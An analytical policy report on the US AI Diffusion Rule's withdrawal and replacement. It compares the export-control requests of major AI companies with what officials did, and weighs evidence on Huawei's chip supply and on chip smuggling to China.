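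A more serious problem is that Anthropic's largest example by number of chips is not evidence that China was obtaining tens of thousands of AI chips. Anthropic wrote that "one major smuggling operation" had sent 53,000 banned American chips, worth $12 million, to China through a South Korean company. That comes to about $226 per chip. Anthropic's own estimate of the price of 1,700 H100s implies about $23,500 for each one, roughly 100 times as much. The operation also began in August 2020, more than two years before the first American controls on AI chips, though it may have violated some other export control.

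The case in Singapore is much more relevant. Prosecutors there were pursuing a fraud case involving $390 million of American servers. According to Anthropic, they alleged a scheme to send servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. The headline of the Reuters report Anthropic cited mentions the servers and the sum but not DeepSeek, and the allegations were unproven. But the sum is large enough to matter. At $23,500 each, it would buy about 16,600 H100s, or fewer if part of the money paid for the rest of the servers. Singapore was in Tier 2, and under the small-order exception a smuggler would have needed about ten separate buyers to obtain that many in a year.

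Anthropic also claimed, citing the technology news site The Information, that several smuggling operations regularly made deals worth more than $100 million. A year later, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) noted that federal prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced American chips to China. That is more than six times the sum in the Singapore case.

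These cases support Anthropic's general claim that companies were moving AI chips to China in bulk, but independent estimates are a better guide to the total. The Supermicro charges also point to a weakness in the small-order exception that Anthropic had not raised. BIS relied on exporters to collect certificates and report shipments, which would not help much if people at the exporter were part of the scheme.

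### Anthropic's position in 2026

Anthropic kept asking for strict export controls after the government withdrew the rule. It welcomed much of the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan but called such controls a crucial next step. In January 2026, when the United States was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it would be "a big mistake to ship these chips". He compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Nvidia was by then a major investor in Anthropic, as Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) pointed out.

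The company gave its fullest account of its later position on 14 May 2026, in a paper that describes two possible outcomes of the competition between the United States and China by 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and in the other the two countries are nearly level. Anthropic made three recommendations for reaching the first:

- Close loopholes in the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and spend more on enforcement.
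- Stop Chinese developers from copying the abilities of American models by collecting their answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts, which Anthropic calls distillation attacks.
- Promote the export of American AI hardware and models.

The shortage of Chinese chips is still central to the argument. Anthropic cites an analysis which found that Huawei would produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also answers an objection it had largely passed over in 2025, that a shortage of chips forces Chinese developers to invent more efficient methods. Anthropic argues that finding such methods takes many experiments, which need chips. ChinAI's newsletter issue *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of "an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence". That is too harsh for this passage, which addresses a real counterargument,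 though Anthropic could have used its examples more carefully in 2025.

The three recommendations do not include caps on countries like India. In 2025 Anthropic praised the caps for ensuring that American companies would build AI infrastructure at home, but in 2026 it wanted the government to spread trusted American infrastructure around the world before Chinese companies could establish themselves. Oracle, Microsoft and OpenAI had made versions of that argument in 2025. Anthropic combined this argument with its older concern about smuggling. In its pessimistic scenario, Chinese developers use American chips smuggled into China, rented abroad or bought under license, which frees Huawei's and Alibaba's older chips for data centers in poorer countries.

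Anthropic also returned to remote access, citing a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their leading models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. US export law still did not prevent this, though the AI Diffusion Rule's restrictions on cloud training would have covered some of it. Anthropic wanted Washington to close the gap with tighter controls, but did not specify whether they should apply to the cloud company, the Chinese customer or the country hosting the data center.

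## How the rule was withdrawn and which requests were met

On 7 May 2025, news broke that the Trump administration planned to rescind the rule. BIS was still collecting comments on it, and companies had to comply in eight days. A BIS spokesperson called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised "a much simpler rule", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Nvidia welcomed the decision the same day. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had submitted a comment asking BIS to keep to the schedule.

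### What the executives told the Senate

The Senate Commerce Committee held its hearing the next day. Its chairman, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, opened by saying that the rule would have handed key markets to China and that he was very pleased Trump planned to rescind it. He added that he and the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, had together urged the Biden administration not to adopt it. Cantwell wanted American chips sold widely, with checks that they did not end up in China and a guarantee that the buyers' countries would admit American cloud companies.

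The fullest record of the hearing is Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). Microsoft's Brad Smith told Senator Andy Kim that the Commerce Department had drafted controls the country needed to keep chips from being diverted to China or used by the wrong people there. But he wanted to "get rid of the quantitative caps". By imposing them, he said, the United States had told about 120 countries that they could not rely on American supply. This matched his written testimony. He also asked senators to help the administration "get this right", as though officials might still edit the rule rather than scrap it.

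CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, was vaguer. In his opening statement he said that export controls could be "calibrated" to deal with security risks while still spreading American technology. Cantwell then told him that if Malaysia could certify that no chips were going on to China, American companies should get access to its market in return. Intrator replied that countries unable to get American technology would use something else, even if it was worse, but he did not say whether such a certification would satisfy him.

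OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Kim that "we want the whole world on the US stack", from the chips to services like ChatGPT. That is an argument for exports, but it doesn't show what he thought of tiers or caps. Reuters, in a report carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, wrote that Cruz, Altman and Lisa Su, the head of the chip maker AMD, "all applauded the decision at the hearing". Altman mentioned neither the rule nor the decision in his opening statement or in his answers to the first 18 senators. If Reuters was right, he must have welcomed the decision late in the hearing. That would have gone further than OpenAI's March filing, in which the company asked for better tiers rather than an end to them.

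### What the May announcement did

BIS officially announced the rescission on 13 May, two days before comments were due. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), it argued that the rule would have burdened companies and stifled innovation, and that it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, who led BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. BIS promised a regulation to formalize the rescission and a replacement rule after that, but gave no date for either.

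A press release could not remove the rule, which had been in effect since January. BIS had to publish another regulation in the Federal Register to do that. The law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out soon afterwards that BIS had not done so and that the regulations were unchanged. An American exporter shipping 5,000 H100s to an Indian company in June 2025 therefore still legally needed a license, although BIS had promised not to punish anyone for going without one. Another law firm, Pillsbury, wrote that this left companies to make "risk-based decisions" about whether to comply.

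Export controls from before January 2025 stayed in force. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, counted more than 40 countries to which exports still required a license under earlier Biden rules.

BIS also issued three guidance documents on the day of the announcement:

- **Chinese chips.** BIS warned that anyone who bought or used Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D risked breaking US export law, because Huawei had probably obtained the chips in violation of it.
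- **Training for Chinese companies.** An exporter might need a license if it knew that a foreign cloud provider would use the chips to train a model for a company based in China, and that the model was meant for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.
- **Diversion.** BIS listed warning signs, such as a customer that had bought no advanced chips before 2022 or one that gave a home address for a large order.

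None of these was a regulation, but they had some legal force. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) explains that many export controls apply only if a company knows about a prohibited use, and that a company that had received such warnings would find it harder to claim it didn't know. The warning about Huawei also partly met OpenAI's request for "global bans" on Chinese AI hardware.

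### The replacement that BIS withdrew

BIS wrote in its spring 2025 regulatory agenda that it intended to rescind "portions" of the rule and issue a more streamlined framework for deploying American AI securely abroad. It then published nothing on the subject for the rest of the year. Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows federal rulemaking, reported that a draft reached the White House for review on 26 February 2026.

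The draft was not obviously simpler, since companies would have needed American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips to any country. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported this requirement. According to a Reuters report carried by Republic World (2026), foreign firms that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances between governments, and officials were considering requiring security guarantees or investment in American data centers for purchases of 200,000 or more.

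The assurances resemble the agreements Anthropic had wanted with high-risk countries before they hosted more than 50,000 chips. Anthropic would have required them only where smuggling was likely, but this draft did not sort countries into tiers. A buyer in Germany, a Tier 1 country under the AI Diffusion Rule, could therefore have faced more conditions than under that rule, which the administration had rejected as overly bureaucratic.

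The Commerce Department denied that it was returning to the old approach, which it called "burdensome, overreaching and disastrous", according to Bloomberg's report in The Edge Singapore. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the government withdrew the draft rule on 13 March without giving a reason. An official said that all discussions had been preliminary.

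### Did non-enforcement open a gap?

Since November 2023, subsidiaries of Chinese companies had needed a license for advanced AI chips even if they were in another country, such as Malaysia. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into its new worldwide license requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement in May 2025, exporters could not be sure whether such subsidiaries still needed a license.

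BIS answered a year later, on 31 May 2026. It wrote in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the subsidiary did need a license, because the requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and the non-enforcement policy had never covered it. Reuters wrote in *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* that the administration had "left the door open" over the previous year. An industry source told Reuters that exporters had shipped hundreds of thousands of chips in that time. Trump officials disputed that there had been any gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

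The officials have a reasonable legal case. The regulations never stopped requiring a license for the subsidiary, and BIS's 2025 announcement objected only to "new" requirements. Their case is weaker on whether exporters could have been expected to understand this. Kessler had told his staff not to enforce the rule, and BIS did not mention an exception for the part carried over from 2023. The 2026 guidance also assured legitimate data center operators that they did not have to stop using their chips, which suggests BIS thought some of them had bought chips without the necessary licenses.

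The figure of 200,000 H100s is much less certain, since it comes from one anonymous source. If correct, it would be four times the ordinary cap that the AI Diffusion Rule had set for a whole country. BIS could have prevented the confusion with a one-sentence clarification in May 2025.

In July 2026, Smith complained about a similar lack of clarity, though over AI models rather than chips. He told Nolan that the country had "regulation without transparent or complete rules", and that "without rules, businesses can't plan". Officials had made Anthropic withdraw two models, then pressed OpenAI to delay the public launch of GPT-5.6. Smith thought that the government had only an export control to deal with risky models, and that this was the wrong tool.

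His complaint also applies to chips. In 2025 he argued that caps made it impossible for foreign customers to count on American supply. The government then lifted the caps but did not replace them with a settled rule, and for a few weeks in early 2026 it considered requiring permits worldwide. During this time a bank in Poland could buy all the American computing power it wanted, but it knew no better than before what it could buy in three years.

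### The rule of November 2026

BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, a little over 18 months after announcing that it would. It did so in an interim final rule on Chinese companies' remote access to American chips. BIS (2026) stated that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, although BIS normally writes export controls itself.

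Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes. BIS removed the control on model weights and several of the license exceptions. It kept the exception for advanced compute manufacturing, as OpenAI had asked, and the worldwide reach of its controls over chips made abroad with American technology. It also restored the pre-2025 license requirements for certain countries and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of diversion risks. Companies based in the United States don't need a license for their own data centers in these five countries, but the exporter has to report the shipments.

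An American cloud company can now ship any number of chips to Malaysia without a license, a large improvement over the AI Diffusion Rule. Universal status under that rule would have let it place at most 7% of its computing power there and imposed the security conditions. A Malaysian company has to apply for a license, but an Indian company with no Chinese parent does not. India, which the rule would have capped, therefore now faces fewer restrictions than Singapore.

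The new control on remote access is stricter than anything BIS had enforced before. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule therefore regulates the chips instead. An exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100-equivalents, to companies from China or other embargoed countries. The limit applies to the combined computing power of linked data centers, so a provider cannot avoid it by dividing a Chinese customer's work among connected buildings.

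Data centers that already provided more than this have 90 days to get a license. Anthropic had asked the US government in May 2026 to close this gap, and the rule closes much of it. But Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about whether earlier data centers could legally serve Chinese customers "contestable", so companies may keep arguing about what the law allowed before November.

The rule is the closest BIS has come to the replacement it promised, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could change the rule afterwards. None of the changes Morrison Foerster describes amounts to the general framework for secure deployment abroad that BIS had planned in 2025.

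### What each company got

| Request | Company | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the rule | Oracle | Met: BIS stopped enforcing it in May 2025 and removed most of it in November 2026 |
| Consult companies before a new rule takes effect | Oracle | Not met: the November 2026 rule took effect at once, with comments afterwards |
| Reduce the burden on American cloud providers | Google | Mostly met, but providers now have to watch for large Chinese customers |
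| Stop limiting chips for friendly countries | Amazon, Microsoft | Met for the caps, though five more countries now need licenses |
| Keep the security conditions | Microsoft | Not met: BIS stopped enforcing them together with the caps |
| Redraw the tiers and promote more countries | OpenAI | Overtaken: BIS dropped the tiers |
| Enforce the rule on schedule | Anthropic | Not met |
| Lower the limit on small orders | Anthropic | Not met: most Tier 2 buyers could order any number of chips without a license |
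| Require agreements with high-risk countries | Anthropic | Not met: a similar idea was in the draft that the government withdrew in March 2026 |
| Give BIS more money for enforcement | Google, Microsoft, Anthropic | Proposed: the White House asked Congress for $122 million more in May 2025 |

The extra money for BIS was only a request to Congress, mainly to counter Chinese technological competition. CSET put the proposed increase at more than 50%.

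Oracle got the withdrawal it wanted but not the change in procedure. Glueck had objected to a rule that took effect before companies could comment, and the Trump administration issued the same type of rule in November 2026. Companies then had 60 days to comment, half as long as the Biden administration had allowed.

Microsoft and OpenAI had asked for amendments, but the rule was withdrawn, including the part Microsoft had praised. Under Smith's plan, an Indonesian company that wanted 20,000 H100s would have had to show that its data center was secure. From May 2025 until November 2026, it could buy them without meeting any such standard, provided it had no Chinese parent. BIS's only substitute for the standard was its list of warning signs.

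The withdrawal removed the reward OpenAI had wanted to offer, since a country no longer had to commit to democratic principles or improve its customs checks to get more chips. But the rule of November 2026 shares much with the plan that Lehane sent to the White House in March 2025. Most countries can buy chips freely, but sales to a few that BIS considers diversion risks require licenses, and American companies have an advantage in building data centers in those few. The resemblance is not evidence that officials used his plan, because they could have arrived at the same list of countries by looking at where smugglers operated.

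### Did company pressure cause the withdrawal?

Companies had already raised both of the reasons BIS gave in May 2025 for withdrawing the rule. Google had complained of burdens on American providers, and Smith had objected to treating partners like Poland as second-tier. CSET wrote that the rule had met significant resistance from American chip and data center companies, including Nvidia and Oracle. The overlap shows that officials knew the companies' arguments and found them useful in public, but it doesn't show that the arguments changed anyone's mind.

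Other explanations are at least as plausible. CSET thought diplomatic concerns had played an important role, because Bloomberg reported on the day of the announcement that the administration was negotiating large chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Foreign governments had also protested. Trump was reversing much of Biden's AI policy in any case, and senators from both parties had opposed the rule before BIS issued it.

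Diplomacy and company pressure are hard to separate here, because Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google were among the companies announcing partnerships in Riyadh that week. An official would have given the same advice whether the aim was to please the Saudi government or Nvidia.

Only Oracle had asked for a complete withdrawal of the rule, which is some evidence that the six companies did not dictate the decision. If officials had been following Microsoft, they could have deleted the caps and kept the rest, which would have taken less work than the replacement they spent 18 months on. The formal comments can't have had much influence either, because the administration announced its decision more than a week before the comment deadline.

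## Would capped countries have bought Chinese chips instead?

Oracle and Microsoft predicted that countries short of American chips would turn to Chinese suppliers, while Anthropic argued that China could not make enough good chips. None of them gave a quantity or a date, so their claims are too vague to test as stated.

The country cap ran through 2027, so that year is a natural end point for the near term. Oracle and Microsoft were right about this period if Chinese suppliers could have spared enough chips to provide similar computing power to a buyer who had reached a limit, and if that buyer would have bought them rather than wait or rent from an American cloud company. Anthropic was wrong if Huawei could have exported, say, 100,000 chips a year without leaving its Chinese customers short.

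The longer-term claim rests on a comparison with Huawei's success in selling network equipment, which both Glueck and Smith cited. That success took more than a decade, so the comparison applies to the early 2030s. For the prediction to come true, Chinese suppliers would need to win a large share of the AI chip market outside China, and a larger one than they would have won without the caps. Anthropic's figures on Chinese production in 2025 aren't enough to test either condition.

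### What happened with network equipment

Huawei began selling telephone network equipment abroad in the late 1990s and overtook Sweden's Ericsson as the world's largest supplier in 2012. It charged low prices, and Chinese state banks lent money to its customers. Replacing the equipment later was expensive, as several European governments found when the United States pressed them to remove it.

Glueck and Smith were right that cheap Chinese equipment can win a world market and be hard to replace. But Huawei won customers who were free to buy from Ericsson, Nokia and others, without an American cap pushing them toward it. Its success shows that Chinese suppliers can win without caps, but is little help in judging how many more customers they would have gained under caps.

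Huawei's success in network equipment is also harder to repeat with AI chips. Until 2020, the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC produced chips for Huawei's network equipment, so Huawei could expand to meet its orders. Huawei now depends mainly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC for AI chips, and SMIC cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines.

Software is another obstacle. Phone companies could buy from Huawei because its equipment followed international standards, but AI developers mostly write for Nvidia's software, CUDA, and have to adapt their work to use Huawei's equivalent, CANN. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. By June 2026 Huawei's chips had helped refine a DeepSeek model after its initial training, but according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek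 model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026), Chinese chip makers were still struggling with training.

Nvidia is also improving faster than Huawei's rivals in network equipment did. A generation of mobile networks lasts about ten years, which gives a follower time to catch up. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per chip to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times by 2027, and Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

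Huawei had a stronger case on price. Epoch AI assumes that an Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000 and an Nvidia B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 does about 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar, but the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, and inference depends on memory bandwidth. A bank in Indonesia that only wanted to run a trained model might therefore have found Huawei's chip good enough.

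### How many chips could Huawei have spared?

Epoch AI's estimates of production give the best picture of supply:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips (H100-equivalents) | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Computing power in 2028, if Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (H100-equivalents) | Just under 1 million | Nearly 100 million |

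Huawei therefore accounts for a tiny share of the two companies' combined computing power, even though it makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached a similar result even assuming Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027.

Huawei could not have maintained even the 2026 level with Chinese parts alone. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its supply of them in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that China can make in quantity.

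Anthropic was right about the shortage in 2025, though it emphasized defective chips more than memory. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* confirms that SMIC still gets far fewer usable chips from each silicon wafer than TSMC does. But SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would expand enough to stop being the bottleneck.

Published figures for Huawei's output are easy to misread because some count dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, rather than finished chips. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a 2025 Bloomberg report carried by Gulf News, describes a plan to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. The Ascend 910C contains two dies, so that plan implied well under 1.6 million finished chips. The same report gives a target of about 600,000 910Cs for 2026, while Epoch AI's later estimate is 430,000.

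Chinese customers could have used nearly all of this. Companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need millions of AI chips, according to a Bloomberg report carried by IEEE ComSoc, and Nvidia sold an estimated one million of its H20s in 2024. Huawei has since taken much of that business. Eric Xu, one of its leaders, said Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to *Глава Huawei* (2026), a report from the Russian technology site ServerNews.

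Demand in Tier 2 was also too large for Huawei to meet. CSIS expected Malaysia to have about 3.5 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2027, nearly half of it designed for Nvidia's most advanced chips. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment use roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so that portion, about 1.7 gigawatts, could power about 1.2 million H100s. That is more than Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Huawei was therefore least able to supply the countries that had the most reason to look for another supplier.

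Beijing could still have favored a few countries. Five percent of Huawei's 2026 output would be 44,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as the country cap. So in the near term, China could have filled the gap for one or two moderately ambitious countries, but not for Malaysia, India and the Gulf states together.

The early 2030s are harder to judge. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is only 12% to 18% of Nvidia's expected output for 2028, but Huawei would not need to match Nvidia to fill foreign orders. A twentieth of the lower figure, or 600,000 H100-equivalents, would be enough to fill the country cap in 12 countries.

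### What Huawei sold abroad

Huawei tried for more than a year to export Ascend chips without completing a deal, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). By December 2026, the known projects were small, undecided or based in China.

| Date | Project | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Offers to buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia | About 2,000 chips | No completed deal |
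| August 2026 | Bid to build data centers for Egypt's government | 2,008 chips | Egypt announced a larger project using Nvidia technology |
| September 2026 | Malaysia's national AI project | $494 million, number of chips unclear | Government leaning toward Huawei, nothing signed |
| November 2026 | Cluster in southern China for foreign customers | $150 million | In operation |

The 2025 offers are the most direct evidence for Anthropic's side. Huawei offered only its second-best model because it could not make enough of the better 910C. A year later it could offer Egypt the newer 950DT, so its supply had improved, and in June 2026 it was also considering Latin America, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026).

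The Egyptian bid shows how small these exports were. If each chip has about half the computing power of an H100, as Epoch AI estimates for the 950DT, the whole order provides about as much as 1,000 H100s. The AI Diffusion Rule's small-order exception would have let Egypt's government buy that much from an American company without a license. So the rule would not have forced Egypt to choose Huawei for this project.

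But the rule could have made it harder for Washington to compete. Lee (2026) reports in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* that the State Department tried to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, and that Egypt then announced a 200-megawatt, $1 billion data center built on Nvidia technology. A full 200-megawatt site could hold about 140,000 H100s, nearly three times the country cap. At the price Patel and colleagues used, $1 billion would buy only about 50,000, which would still use up the whole cap. The American companies could have built the site only under one of the special approvals. If one of them had owned 140,000 H100-equivalents there under universal status, it would have needed to own two million worldwide.

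Malaysia is the best evidence for Oracle and Microsoft's argument, since no other foreign government is known to have openly preferred Chinese AI chips to American ones. But the AI Diffusion Rule was not limiting Malaysia's supply of American chips, because BIS had stopped enforcing it 16 months earlier. Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, describes Malaysia's AI project as a way to get more control over national data. A government with that aim may want to avoid American suppliers even if they can deliver as many chips as it needs.

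*Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reports that Malaysia was considering Huawei's 910C, one of the models in BIS's May 2025 warning. That warning may have discouraged other customers, so the lack of completed deals does not prove that nobody wanted Huawei's chips.

The other way to export computing power is to rent it out from China. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) describes a new Huawei cluster for foreign customers that cost one billion yuan, or about $150 million. At $20,000 per chip, that would pay for at most 7,500 chips, or about 3,750 H100-equivalents. Huawei also began selling its Ascend 950 cloud service to overseas customers on 30 November 2026 and said the platform could sustain a training run for 40 days, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing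 service to overseas markets* (2026).

The comparison with phone networks only partly holds because AI chips, unlike phone networks, can be rented from abroad. This makes switching to Chinese chips easier but also less permanent. An Indonesian company short of American chips could rent Huawei's without importing any, and return to an American provider later if it had not adapted too much of its software to Huawei's chips.

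### Chinese models on American chips

A country can use Chinese AI without buying Chinese chips. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so a company in India can download one and run it on Nvidia chips. Microsoft and Amazon began offering DeepSeek's R1 on their cloud services in January 2025. When a foreign customer uses R1 on these services, China gains a user for its model while an American company sells the computing power.

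OpenAI's warning that Beijing would press countries to adopt DeepSeek was about AI models, not the chips Oracle had warned about. CSIS argued that scarce computing power would push Tier 2 developers toward efficient open models, many of them Chinese. That could have increased DeepSeek's influence without helping Huawei, because developers with few chips would want the best available.

The two markets could become more closely linked. If Chinese developers design their models for Ascend chips first, foreign users of those models will have a reason to buy the chips. In Epoch AI's account, this could happen as developers find faults in Huawei's software, Huawei fixes them, and more developers then use it. But when CSIS published its analysis in 2025, only two of 263 AI models with known hardware had used Ascend chips. Epoch AI reports that Chinese developers now use domestic chips more often,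 but still choose Nvidia's when they can get them.

### The think tanks' case

Brookings made the critics' case within ten days of the rule's release, predicting that the caps would create an artificial shortage in about 150 countries, raise chip prices and push governments toward suppliers outside American control. It thought Brazil, India, Israel and the UAE could invest in new sources of computing power, and that some of these efforts would involve closer ties with China. American companies would then sell fewer chips and have less money to develop the next generation.

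This requires somebody to make spare chips eventually, even if Huawei had none in 2025. India could design its own AI chip, but it would probably need TSMC to manufacture it. BIS claimed authority over advanced chips that foreign factories made with American technology, so a sufficiently powerful Indian chip from TSMC would have needed the same license as one from Nvidia.

CSIS offered a more plausible version. It agreed that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term, but suggested that Tier 2 countries might jointly develop less powerful chips for specific commercial tasks. They would then not have to choose between Washington and Beijing, and many of their chips could have stayed below the control threshold. CSIS acknowledged that most such designs were at an early stage.

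CSIS also described how the rule might have kept customers on American systems. The owner of a new data center in Malaysia who couldn't get enough chips would have empty racks and loans to repay. The quickest solution would be to lease the space to an American cloud company with universal status, and local customers would then become tied to that company's systems. CSIS still thought that a large enough restricted market would eventually attract alternatives.

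Supporters of strict controls could strongly argue that, in the near term, Huawei couldn't make enough chips to supply the capped countries. The Council on Foreign Relations expected China's own chip shortage to get worse as demand grew. It was writing about chip sales to China, not the country caps, but Huawei's limited capacity matters to both. Supporters can add that every Ascend chip Huawei sends to Malaysia is one fewer for developers in China, so exports would help Washington limit China's computing power but hurt its effort to limit Huawei's reach abroad.

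They had less to offer on the longer term. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* supported the rule's purpose more than its caps. It defended using export controls to steer computing power toward the United States and its partners, and noted that only three of the 29 models trained on the scale of GPT-4 by January 2025 were Chinese. But it warned that overly broad rules could strain cooperation with other countries, and called for a "streamlined successor" to the rule.

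### What nobody could observe

BIS never enforced the caps, so no country reached one and had to decide whether to buy Chinese chips instead. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is much better on whether China could have supplied those chips than on whether countries would have bought them. Caps on American sales would not have given Huawei more memory, so its memory shortage would probably have been about as severe with the rule in force. But most foreign buyers could get Nvidia's chips during those years, so their choices are weak evidence of what they would have done if BIS had refused a license.

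China is the closest real example. After Washington restricted Nvidia's sales there, customers bought more from Huawei, as Oracle and Microsoft would have expected. But Beijing wanted its companies to use domestic chips anyway, and Huawei had strong reasons to serve them first. India, by contrast, would have kept access to tens of thousands of American chips and could have rented more from American providers.

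The November 2026 rule may be a better test, because it requires licenses for companies in Malaysia and four other countries but not for most companies in India. If companies in those five countries start buying many more Chinese chips than similar companies in India, that would support Oracle and Microsoft's argument. The comparison would be imperfect, because American cloud companies can still build in the five countries without a license, and Malaysia was considering Huawei before the rule existed.

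Researchers would need several kinds of data to make good use of that test:

- Huawei's shipments by country and model, including computing power it rents out from China.
- The bids and prices in public tenders, and whether a buyer who chose Huawei had first failed to get American chips.
- Waiting times for Huawei's customers in China, which would show whether it was exporting spare chips or sacrificing sales at home.
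- The chips on which foreign companies run Chinese open models.

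## Would the caps have reduced smuggling and kept data centers in the United States?

Anthropic predicted that the rule would curb smuggling through third countries, and that without it, cheap energy and foreign state money would draw large AI data centers out of the United States. Nobody could observe the caps' effect on smuggling or on where data centers were built, but prosecutors and journalists have described several smuggling schemes in enough detail to compare them with the rule's provisions. Governments and companies have also announced, licensed and partly built data centers in the Gulf that are large enough to compare with the caps.

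### How smuggled chips reach China

A large smuggling scheme usually begins with a sale that looks legal. A company in Southeast Asia presents itself as a data center operator, orders servers containing Nvidia chips and passes the seller's checks. It then hands the servers to brokers, who take them to China. Dealers there can sell them openly because Chinese law doesn't forbid it, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Before the AI Diffusion Rule, an exporter generally needed no license to ship these chips to a buyer in Singapore or Malaysia unless the buyer's parent was based in China or another embargoed country.

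Inspections don't always catch smuggling. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee describes a case in which smugglers learned of an upcoming inspection, copied the serial numbers of Supermicro servers they had already sent to China, and attached the copies to other equipment.

Small deals use similar routes. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth only $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS counted only chips identified explicitly in documents, so its figure shows how little of the trade appears in public records.

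### How many chips?

Three groups have estimated the total. The table gives their figures as Epoch AI converted them into H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. It first added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, discounted them for errors and for chips that never arrived, and allowed for undetected schemes. This gave a median of about 530,000. It then multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave about 700,000. Its combined estimate is 660,000, which would account for about a third of China's total AI computing power.

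The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI thought that investigators and journalists might have found anywhere from 10% to 80% of it. The three groups' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the figure for 2024 by CNAS, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from the same study. CNAS (2025) relied partly on 132 listings on Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. Its researchers called this data patchy and probably unreliable.

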